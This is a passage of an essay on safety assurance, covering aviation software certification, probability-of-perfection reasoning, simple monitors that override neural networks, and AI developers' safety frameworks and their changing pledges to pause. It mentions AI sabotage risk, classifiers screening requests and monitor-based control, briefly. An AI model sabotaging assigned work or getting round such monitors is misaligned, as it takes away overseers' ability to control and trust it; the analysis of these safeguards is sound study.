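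A more recent case is harder to classify. In October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots, and several people needed hospital treatment. Airbus announced the next month that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, which for most was a return to an earlier version of the software. One analyst could record a hardware failure because radiation is a physical disturbance. Another could reasonably blame the newer software if the older version protected the aircraft and the newer one did not.

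The service record therefore gives some support to the narrow linking premise that software approved under DO-178B or DO-178C seldom causes harm through coding errors, but less to the broader premise that it seldom causes harm at all. Rushby concluded that the standard seems effective at removing coding errors, though at great cost. Even the narrow premise depends on incomplete data, because outsiders usually learn of a software fault only after it has caused an incident serious enough to investigate.

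### What else could explain the good record?

Airlines might have had a good record without DO-178C. Rushby suggests several other causes, which could all operate alongside the standard. The table gives a comparison that would help test each cause.

| Possible cause | How it would prevent failures | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture | Experienced companies care about the purpose of the rules and not just their wording | New and experienced suppliers that build similar software to the same level |
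| Learning from accidents | Investigators find causes, and the industry changes its designs and rules | Kinds of fault that past investigations have exposed, and kinds that none has |
| Slow change | New aircraft resemble old ones, so designers seldom meet unfamiliar problems | New functions and long-established functions, at the same level |
| System testing | Tests of the whole aircraft expose faults that software checks missed | Faults found before the software passes its DO-178C reviews, and faults found afterwards |
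| Oversight | Aircraft manufacturers and the authority's delegates catch suppliers' mistakes | Similar projects with closer and looser supervision |

Outsourcing aviation software has created something like an experiment on culture and oversight. Rushby warned in 2011 that manufacturers were sending much of their software work to companies in countries with no tradition of aviation safety. The engineers who checked compliance there were outside consultants, who might know less about the system, and manufacturers supervised these suppliers less closely than before, although the standard stayed the same. If outsourced software had more dangerous faults than similar software from established suppliers, this would suggest that safety had depended heavily on culture and supervision. Making the comparison would require fault records from both groups.

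These comparisons test the rival causes, but testing the standard itself requires varying compliance while keeping everything else the same. Comparing Level A software with Level C software in service doesn't do this, because companies probably also give the most critical functions more experienced staff, simpler designs and better backups. Level A software could therefore fail less often even if its extra objectives had no effect.

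A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers could take 20 programs that had met the objectives for Level C and choose ten at random for the additional work that Level A requires. An independent team would then search all 20 for dangerous faults without knowing which had received the extra work. If those ten had clearly fewer faults, the extra work would be the most likely reason. The trial wouldn't measure some other ways a standard might help, such as discouraging incompetent companies from entering the business.

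Researchers testing whether compliant development leads to fewer failures would have to count faults, because accidents are too rare. A fleet whose software caused accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 90 percent chance of flying 100 million hours without one. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be about 37 percent.

Cheaper studies also have problems. Graydon and Holloway point out that one company may log every defect while another logs only those it finds after its first tests, so their totals can't be compared. Researchers can plant faults in a program and count the faults that people find with a given technique, but professionals are hard to recruit, and results from a small program may not apply to a large one. A project that relies on SPARK and mathematical proof can comply with DO-178C, and so can one that relies on reviews and tests, so a result for one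 might be weak evidence about the other. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect companies' data and remove identifying details before passing it to researchers.

The good record may not carry over to future aircraft, which Rushby, in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, expects to be more autonomous and more closely integrated with ground systems. Software size alone could be a problem. Rushby cites a historical trend in which flight software doubles in size every two years, a 32-fold increase in ten. If the standard worked as well as before and the number of faults per line stayed the same, there would be 32 times as many faults.

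### Do safety cases work any better?

If the evidence for DO-178C is unsatisfactory, a regulator might prefer to ask for a safety case. But we would still have to ask whether systems with safety cases fail less often than they would have without them.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found very little research on whether compliant development leads to fewer failures. All three work at the University of York, where much of the safety case method originated, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They describe published reports of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The projects and their ways of reporting results differ so much that comparing them is very difficult.

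The main study that Habli and colleagues discuss is *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017). It relies on interviews with practitioners and on published literature, which contained very little systematic empirical work. Practitioners' good opinion is some evidence that safety cases help, but people who have spent months writing one may overestimate how much it helped.

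Habli and colleagues list seven claims that Rinehart and colleagues drew from this material. For example, supporters claim that assurance cases (the general term for arguments of this kind) organise information better than conventional methods, assign responsibility better, and offer a more efficient route to certification. None of the seven directly states that systems with an assurance case have fewer accidents. Most concern the process of assurance, so they would need a further premise linking that process to safety before they could support a claim about safety.

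Writing a safety case leaves engineers less time to test the system or look for hazards. Habli and colleagues therefore think the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives, and under what circumstances. A company could get some benefit from a safety case even if spending the money on something else would have made its system safer.

They also want researchers to explain how a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, and to test that explanation against rivals. Writing out the argument may expose a missing step and lead the engineers to change the design. If so, project records should contain design changes that began with a gap in the argument. Alternatively, specialists may write the document after the engineers have made the important decisions, so that it adds cost without changing the design. The records would then contain few such changes, and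 the engineers might hardly know what is in the safety case. The Nimrod safety case looks much more like the second possibility, but one notorious failure can't show which is typical.

Researchers could test reviewers more directly by planting several serious flaws in the evidence for a real system, then presenting it to some reviewers as a safety case and to others as a compliance report. If the safety-case group found more of the flaws in the same time, this would be evidence that the explicit argument helps. The experiment would also test Nancy Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because a persuasive argument might lead reviewers to find fewer flaws. Habli and colleagues say research of this kind is difficult because companies seldom publish their safety cases or share their data, the work takes a lot of time, and there is little money for it.

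## How much can process evidence tell us about failure rates?

Nobody has measured how much compliance with DO-178C lowers the failure rate of aircraft software, so any figure has to be inferred. Rushby calls this a "conundrum" because the requirement for catastrophic failures is a rate, one in a billion flight hours, while the process produces evidence of correctness.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of development, such as how quickly defects are found, because the committee that wrote it had no confidence in the results of the available methods.

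Software can have a failure rate even though a bug causes a failure every time the program meets the circumstances that trigger it. Rushby points out that these circumstances arise partly at random, so there is a definite probability that the next flight will include them.

### How far testing can go

The obvious way to find a failure rate is to run the software and count the failures. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, Rushby gives the time needed as 114,000 years, or about a billion hours.

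Running many copies of a system at once doesn't shorten testing enough to measure very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Ten copies would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before one of them failed. Ten thousand copies would still take about 114 years, and a single failure is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

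Testing faster than real time works only for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A flight control program receives ten or more inputs a second and usually keeps its computer busy already, which leaves little room to speed up the tests.

Butler and Finelli also looked at fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

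Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for T hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is T/(T + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, and the assessor would have to watch it for a billion hours to give it an even chance of running for another billion. Anyone who wants to be more confident than this needs good reasons for confidence before the test begins.

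In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although people often cite these results as one. They write that faster computers have made it feasible to simulate far more tests, but that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment reliably recognises a wrong answer.

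### The probability of perfection

Process evidence might supply the missing reasons for confidence if we could say what it is evidence of. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, made an early case for treating it as evidence that software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Developers who review requirements and prove properties of code are trying to remove every dangerous fault, and they may succeed if the software is simple enough.

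Process evidence is better suited to supporting a claim that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail, than a claim about its failure rate. A reviewer who reads the code considers everything it could do. A thorough review can make it more likely that no run will fail, but the reviewer learns little about what fraction of runs will. Level A could therefore justify more confidence than Level B without anyone having to say how often a Level B program fails. Treating process evidence as support for perfection also clears up the confusion between confidence and failure rates in safety integrity levels. Littlewood and Strigini say that good practice is evidence for the probability of perfection, and not for any particular failure rate above zero.

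The probability of perfection is a degree of belief. Rushby suggests picturing it as the share of programs that would never fail dangerously, out of all those that comparable teams might have written for the same job with the same amount of checking.

The link to failure takes two lines. On a randomly chosen demand, such as a flight or a call on a reactor's shutdown system,

P(failure) = P(perfect) × P(failure given perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect).

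Perfect software can't fail, so the first product is zero. That leaves

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect).

The two sides are equal if both factors are exact, and the "≤" allows for cautious estimates. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that a program is imperfect, and imperfect versions fail at most once in 100 demands, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most 1 in 1,000.

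### Rushby's figures for reactors and aircraft

Regulators in different industries require evidence about different factors. In Rushby's account, nuclear regulators assume that a reactor's protection software is imperfect, setting P(imperfect) to 1, and require enough random testing to show, typically, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that ordinary good development gives a 9 in 10 chance of perfection, the tests would have to show only that imperfect software fails less than once in 100. At 95 percent confidence, the number of failure-free tests would drop from about 3,000 to about 300.

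Aircraft certifiers in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, which sets P(failure given imperfect) to 1. Process evidence alone then has to justify confidence that P(imperfect) is below 10⁻⁹. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, call that much confidence "completely implausible".

Rushby had already suggested a more modest reading of the aviation record. Given the incidents involving software, he thought the true failure rate might be about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive testing as complete systems, for which software developers claim no credit. If that testing shows that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 hours, the development process has to account only for the remaining factor of 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴. Software developed to Level A might therefore have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, instead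 of 1 in a billion. In a talk, Rushby said he didn't know which reading was true.

The share of programs that are imperfect is probably higher than 1 in 10,000. Service experience reveals only the product of that share and the rate at which imperfect programs fail, so the less often they fail, the more of them there must be to produce a rate of 10⁻⁷. If a program failed every thousand hours, the failures would show up within months on a busy fleet. It seems likelier that a larger share of programs are imperfect and that each fails very rarely. The same record would fit 1 program in 100 being imperfect and failing once in 100,000 hours. In their later work, Bloomfield and Rushby use a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection as their example.

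### From a rate to a lifetime

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that no credible pair of values yields 10⁻⁹ per hour. They go back to the requirement behind that figure, which is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the whole operational life of an aircraft type. Let t be the probability of perfection and q the chance that imperfect software fails on a given flight. Then

P(no failure in n flights) = t + (1 − t)(1 − q)ⁿ.

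The probability that a system never fails is at least the probability that it is perfect, meaning free of faults that could cause failure, no matter how many demands it faces. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90 percent sure that it will never fail in that time, an assessor could establish that its failure rate is at most one in 100,000 demands. A 90 percent probability of perfection would also be enough, even if the system faced ten million demands.

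Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept this claim by itself. In the remaining 10 percent of cases, the software might fail on one flight in a hundred. They add that an authority that certified ten aircraft types on this basis should expect one of them to have a dangerous fault. So we also need some evidence of how badly imperfect software might behave, which failure-free operation can provide.

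### Combining process evidence with failure-free operation

Suppose a program has met n demands without failing, and we want the chance that it will survive n more. Let x be the chance that an imperfect version would have survived the first n. A perfect program always survives, so the chance of getting through the first n demands is t + (1 − t)x. An imperfect program gets through both sets with probability x², if the demands are independent and nothing about the software or its use changes. The chance of surviving the second set, given survival of the first, is therefore

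(t + (1 − t)x²) / (t + (1 − t)x).

Nobody knows x. Strigini and Povyakalo don't want to ask experts to estimate it, because people judge probabilities well only when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts on critical software see few products and rarely learn their true failure rates. The alternative is to use the x that gives the worst answer, a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2011 to bound the average chance of failure.

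The worst case is an intermediate x, where imperfect software could pass the first n demands and then fail during the next n. If the software fails quickly (x near 0), the first n demands would almost certainly have exposed it. If it hardly ever fails (x near 1), it will probably survive the next n as well. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives (1 − t)x² + 2tx − t = 0, which has the solution x = √t / (1 + √t). The chance of surviving the next n demands is then 2√t / (1 + √t).

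For t = 0.5, the worst x is about 0.414. Out of 1,000 such programs, 500 are perfect and 500 are not. About 207 of the imperfect ones handle the first n demands without failure, which leaves 707 programs in service. About 86 of those 207 also handle the second n without failure, so 586 of the 707 programs in service do, or 83 percent.

Spreading belief over several possible failure rates for imperfect software can only improve the answer for a given average, because the average of x² is never less than the square of the average x.

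The same calculation works for longer and shorter periods:

| Probability of perfection, t | Survive n/10 more demands | Survive n more | Survive 10n more | Never fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful bound | No useful bound | No useful bound | No useful bound |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.99 |

Each number is the least confidence that the evidence supports, if t is right. With t = 0, the expression for n more demands reduces to x, which could have any value, so failure-free operation guarantees no minimum confidence without some belief in perfection. (In Littlewood and Strigini's example, the assessor with no opinion reached 50 percent only because "no opinion" there means a particular set of starting beliefs.) A moderate belief in perfection and a moderate amount of failure-free operation together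 support a fairly strong prediction, as long as it doesn't cover many more demands than the system has already handled.

Assumptions that sound cautious can produce much more optimistic answers. Suppose the assessor treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for imperfect software, which means it fails on half of all demands on average. If the prior probability that the software is perfect is t = 0.5, then 1,000 successes imply a 99.95 percent chance of 1,000 more, because the assumption makes imperfect software so bad that a few successes seem to rule it out.

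*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that starting beliefs chosen to be pessimistic about one measure of reliability can be optimistic about another. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the theory by finding the lowest chance of future failure-free operation over collections of starting beliefs.

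### Building confidence in stages

An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, and Bloomfield and Rushby suppose about 1,000 test flights before certification. That is far too few to raise the lower bound on the probability of a failure-free lifetime much above t. They argue that, at first, the authority needs only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, with a larger fleet. With t = 0.9 and 1,000 successful test flights, the probability of completing the next 10,000 flights without a failure is at least 92.7 percent.

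Multiplying the figures for successive stages understates the chance of surviving them all. Seventeen doublings take a fleet from 1,000 flights to about 131 million, and 0.974 to the 17th power is 0.64, but the chance of surviving all those flights is at least 0.9. Each 0.974 assumes a different worst-case failure rate, and the same software can't have all of those rates.

Early passengers bear more uncertainty than later ones. Littlewood and Strigini suggested setting a less stringent requirement for some systems when they first enter service. They wanted this treated openly as a decision about acceptable risk, rather than justified by overstating the technical evidence.

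A single dangerous failure ends the argument, because the software is then known to be imperfect and t becomes zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right. When a supposedly faultless product fails, people usually either show that the fault is tolerable or take the product out of service and fix it, which creates a new product with a new t. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are faulty and the fleet keeps flying.

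The 737 MAX crashes also pose a problem for the theory. Its defenders argue that the crashes don't refute it, because Boeing wasn't following established safety requirements and FAA oversight was weak. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to use. To avoid giving MCAS a 90 percent probability of perfection in 2017, an assessor would have needed to know that the safety culture was unsound.

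### Where does the 90 percent come from?

Everything above depends on t, which is the weakest part of the method. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support it. A company might have built a series of similar products that all turned out to be perfect, or its checks might be known to catch such a high percentage of faults that probably none remain.

A method's good record supports only limited confidence that it will succeed again. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor with no initial opinion, who has seen a method succeed in all n of its uses, should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. Reaching 0.9 takes 8 successes in a row, and reaching 0.99 takes 98. There is also no accepted measure of how closely a new program resembles the old ones. Even if the old products have run for a long time without trouble, nobody can be certain that they were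 perfect.

Calculating t from the parts of a safety case doesn't work well either. Bloomfield and Rushby try the simplest calculation, in which confidence in a claim is the product of the confidence in each thing that supports it. If every claim rests on four others and confidence in each item at the bottom is 0.99, confidence falls to 0.96 one level up, then 0.85, 0.52 and 0.07. They consider this far too pessimistic, because it ignores much of what engineers know about the system. They expect that deciding that confidence exceeds 0.9 will require a "holistic human assessment", so although the formulas are exact, their main input is a judgement.

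Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed two experiments to check that judgement. One would ask certifiers to imagine 100 systems that had met a given group of DO-178C objectives, and to say how many would ever fail because of the kind of fault those objectives address. The other would count the systems in service that have never failed in that way. Strigini and Povyakalo's point about experts who get little feedback applies to the survey. The count seems better, though it would miss faults that haven't yet caused a failure. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that even simple data were missing, such as how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false.

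### Doubts about the other assumptions

Multiplying the two factors can also give the wrong answer when the assessor's doubts about them are correlated. Suppose an assessor thinks a supplier is equally likely to be careful or careless (all figures here are invented). A careful supplier's program has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect and, if imperfect, would fail once in 10,000 demands. A careless supplier's program has a 50 percent chance of being imperfect and would then fail once in 100 demands. Multiplying the average of each factor gives about 0.0013, but the correct figure is the average of the two products, about 0.0025. Rushby's full treatment accounts for this with a joint distribution of beliefs, which the assessor then has to supply.

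Tests may not be independent of each other. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that they are and finds that, as successes accumulate, conservative confidence that the software meets its target rises to a maximum and eventually falls towards zero. One explanation is that a very long run of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this fall can't happen if there is some chance that the software is perfect. Its example is a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 percent confident contains no faults. So some confidence that the software is perfect is useful even to someone who relies mostly on testing.

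The most serious difficulty, at least for aircraft, is that software is perfect only if it meets the right requirements, so MCAS was imperfect however well Boeing wrote the code. The probability of perfection cannot exceed the probability that the requirements are safe, and DO-178C mostly assumes that they are. Flight tests would help only if they included situations that the requirements handle badly, such as a false reading from the angle-of-attack sensor.

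### Large programs and neural networks

Few people would believe that a program with millions of lines of code is perfect. For such software, Bloomfield and Rushby mention another worst-case method, by Bishop and Bloomfield, that starts from an estimate of the number of faults. A fault that causes failures at a rate r has probability e^(−rT) of remaining undetected for T hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is r·e^(−rT). This is greatest when r = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). If developers remove each fault when it first causes a failure, the expected failure rate from N original faults is at most N/(eT). With 10 faults and a million hours of operation, the bound is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Process evidence is used to estimate N, and for a given N, halving the bound requires doubling the operating time.

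Researchers have applied conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that using prior knowledge could have substantial advantages over road testing alone if the car's design gives strong grounds to expect safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could make the necessary mileage feasible, but warns that the miles must come from the same version of the software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several newer methods intended to carry evidence across updates, along with a version of the staged approach in which a company expands its fleet as confidence grows.

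These applications usually replace perfection with a weaker claim. A numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) starts from 80 percent confidence that a vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, where the requirement is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting, conservative confidence that the vehicle meets the requirement is 84 percent. Including 1,000 earlier successes in the old setting raises it to about 90 percent. Most of that confidence comes from the initial 80 percent, which the example takes as given.

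If software is only nearly perfect, its chance of running without failure also has no permanent floor and keeps falling as demands accumulate. Software that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has a 99 percent chance of handling 100 demands without failure, but only a 37 percent chance of handling 10,000. It is also unclear what would justify 80 percent confidence in a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built with machine learning may lack the structure needed to justify claims about them. A network's behaviour comes from training on data, so a reviewer may not be able to follow the reasoning behind it as they could with a hundred lines of shutdown code.

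A developer can avoid claiming perfection for the network by adding a simple monitor that overrides it when it is about to do something dangerous. Two ordinary programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so multiplying their failure probabilities isn't safe. But whether the monitor is perfect doesn't depend on which input arrives. Littlewood and Rushby showed that the chance of both failing on a demand is therefore at most

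P(network fails) × P(monitor imperfect).

If a network fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the combined system would fail at most once in 100,000 demands. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* stresses that any engineer can do this arithmetic.

The monitor has to be simple enough that we can believe it is perfect, and it also has to recognise danger. That is easy if the danger is a speed above a fixed limit. It would have been much harder in the Cruise car, where the monitor would have had to detect a woman underneath the car. A monitor that relied on the car's own pedestrian detection would have missed her too, and one with its own neural network would be no easier to call perfect than the system it monitored.

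## What do AI developers claim about their models?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish a lot about safety, mostly in documents other than safety cases. Their safety frameworks are company-wide policies for assessing and limiting severe risks. Each system card describes a particular model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published risk reports, which assess the combined danger from all its released models.

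These documents mix the same five kinds of claim that a manufacturer might make about a cargo hold. Claims about the product itself are often capability claims, for example that a model isn't good enough at biology to cross a threshold in the framework. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. Capability claims therefore matter more for AI than for halon.

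### Ten extracts

The extracts in the table come from documents that a customer or regulator might read for reassurance about harm. Three are from frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers new laws in California and the European Union. Three are from system cards: Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

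The other four come from Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work people give it, a web page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to its policy, OpenAI's August 2026 notice about its Astra models, and *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), an online comparison that quotes Google DeepMind's framework. They are clear examples from three companies, so they don't show how often developers make each kind of claim.

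| Kind of claim | Developer and subject | The claim | What would show it false, or broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.6 | The overall risk of sabotage is "very low but not negligible" | No single event, since "very low" fixes no number |
| Outcome | Anthropic, on Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguards "prevent it from performing certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use domains" | A user who gets it to perform one of those tasks |
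| Capability | Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4.8 | It "does not advance the capability frontier beyond our most capable model" | Tests in which it does better than that model |
| Capability | OpenAI, on Astra | It "may have a critical level of cyber capability" | Proof that it falls short of that level |
| Design intent | Anthropic, on safeguards planned in 2024 | "designed to prevent misuse of capabilities that could enable severe harm" | Papers showing that the designers aimed at something less |
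| Design intent | OpenAI, on training data | Classifiers are there "to help prevent or reduce" harmful content | Evidence that OpenAI uses them for something else |
| Process compliance | OpenAI, on its risk management | "informed by emerging national and international AI risk management standards" | Evidence that nobody at OpenAI took any notice of them |
| Commitment | Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | A gap of more than six months |
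| Commitment | OpenAI | It won't deploy a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Deployment after OpenAI had judged the risks too high |
| Commitment | Google DeepMind, quoted in *All the lab’s AI safety plans* | Governance bodies will review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | A response that no such body approved |

Anthropic has described a single set of safeguards in several of these ways. In October 2024, it was designing its ASL-3 protections to prevent people from using its models to make weapons. These protections include classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and Claude's replies. Anthropic switched the protections on for the relevant models in May 2025, and its current policy commits it to maintain or improve them. Anthropic also expects that it will still be able to make a strong argument that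 its models don't make catastrophic attacks by individuals or small teams significantly more likely, but it says it "cannot make guarantees" when attackers keep adapting.

The first of these statements is about an aim and the last is a hedged claim about an outcome. None of them gives the fraction of dangerous requests that get through.

The process-compliance extract makes a weaker claim than aircraft manufacturers make about DO-178C. One of the standards it names is ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. An auditor could check whether OpenAI complies with ISO 42001, but a company can be "informed by" a standard without meeting any particular requirement. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework, it made the stronger claim that its practices "align with emerging legal requirements". A regulator could dispute that claim, and even if OpenAI showed that its practices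 were lawful, it would still need a premise linking those laws to a low rate of harm.

### When is a threshold crossed?

Tests can in principle refute a capability claim, but developers find the results increasingly hard to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the threshold's definition as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

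Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on capability assessments alone. A claim about risk therefore partly replaced a claim about capability that had become difficult to defend. This seems to be an improvement, since people care about the risk, but Anthropic also made the capability threshold more demanding. Two weeks later, it replaced AI R&D-4 with a threshold based on how fast AI as a whole improves.

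In version 3.4, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also count the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches double its usual rate, probably because AI is automating the research. In the policy's example of ordinary progress, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

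Anthropic added in July 2026 that the second test is not met if AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the year's gain from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9) in the same year. But progress is no faster than before, so the result is "not crossed". That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it means that a result of "not crossed" tells a reader little about how much of Anthropic's research AI is already doing.

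### A promise is neither true nor false

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that someone who says "I promise to return the book" is, in the right circumstances, making a promise rather than describing anything. The utterance can go wrong, for instance if the speaker doesn't intend to return the book, but Austin didn't think it could be false.

John Searle described the difference as one of direction of fit in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975). If a colleague reports that the book is on your desk and it isn't, her statement doesn't fit the world. If she promised to put it there and it isn't there, she has failed to make the world fit what she said, but she hasn't described it inaccurately.

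Premises in a safety case must be true or false, so a promise can't be one. The premise can instead be a prediction, such as "Anthropic will publish a risk report by December", with the promise as evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the company has kept similar promises, what it would lose by breaking this one, and whether anyone can enforce it.

The prediction also depends on the promise staying in force. Anthropic's policy is voluntary and includes a procedure for changing it, whereas someone who makes a promise normally can't cancel it without asking the person who received it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. By July 2026 the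 policy had gone through nine versions in less than three years, and two versions lasted 27 days each. Most of the changes were small, but a safety case used for six months may well outlast the version it cites.

Wording determines how easily a developer can break a commitment. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards as its risk reports describe them or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore drop a safeguard, report the change and still meet this commitment, although the policy also calls for a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. Anthropic says explicitly that the goals in its safety roadmap are not hard commitments. It also says it "would strongly consider" pausing development in circumstances where the policy doesn't require it to, but nobody could show that it had failed to do so without knowing what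 its executives were thinking.

OpenAI's promise about models with "High" capability is less firm than it looks, because OpenAI itself decides when a risk is sufficiently minimised. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. An outsider might think the remaining risk is far too high, but that would not prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

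### The pledge to pause

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains this pledge.

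The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer. If one company stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

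In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This was a frank description of a weakness in all such frameworks, which is that the company that has to comply also writes the requirements.

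Williams and Freund also report an argument that the pledge discouraged honesty. The company's staff had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so could force the company to stop work.

Anthropic says it changed the policy before it reached the levels at which it might have had to choose between pausing and breaking its pledge. The pledge was therefore never false, and perhaps never broken. But a safety case written in January 2026 with the premise "Anthropic will pause if its safeguards are inadequate" would have lost that premise in February, even though the models had not changed.

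The pledge had also been weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was heading for a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they still consider losing the pledge a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments to act.

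Whether the world is safer without the pledge depends on what rivals and governments would have done during a pause, and nobody has good evidence about that. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably because they think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in place that the company won't honour. That seems right, but the admission is about Anthropic's conduct and is no reason to think the risk is lower.

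Anthropic still promises to delay, but in narrower circumstances. If it has a model that crosses the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### The argument from adherence to a framework

A developer can try to get from its framework to a conclusion about risk as follows:

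1. This model complies with our safety framework.
2. No model that complies with our safety framework poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Therefore this model does not pose an unacceptable risk.

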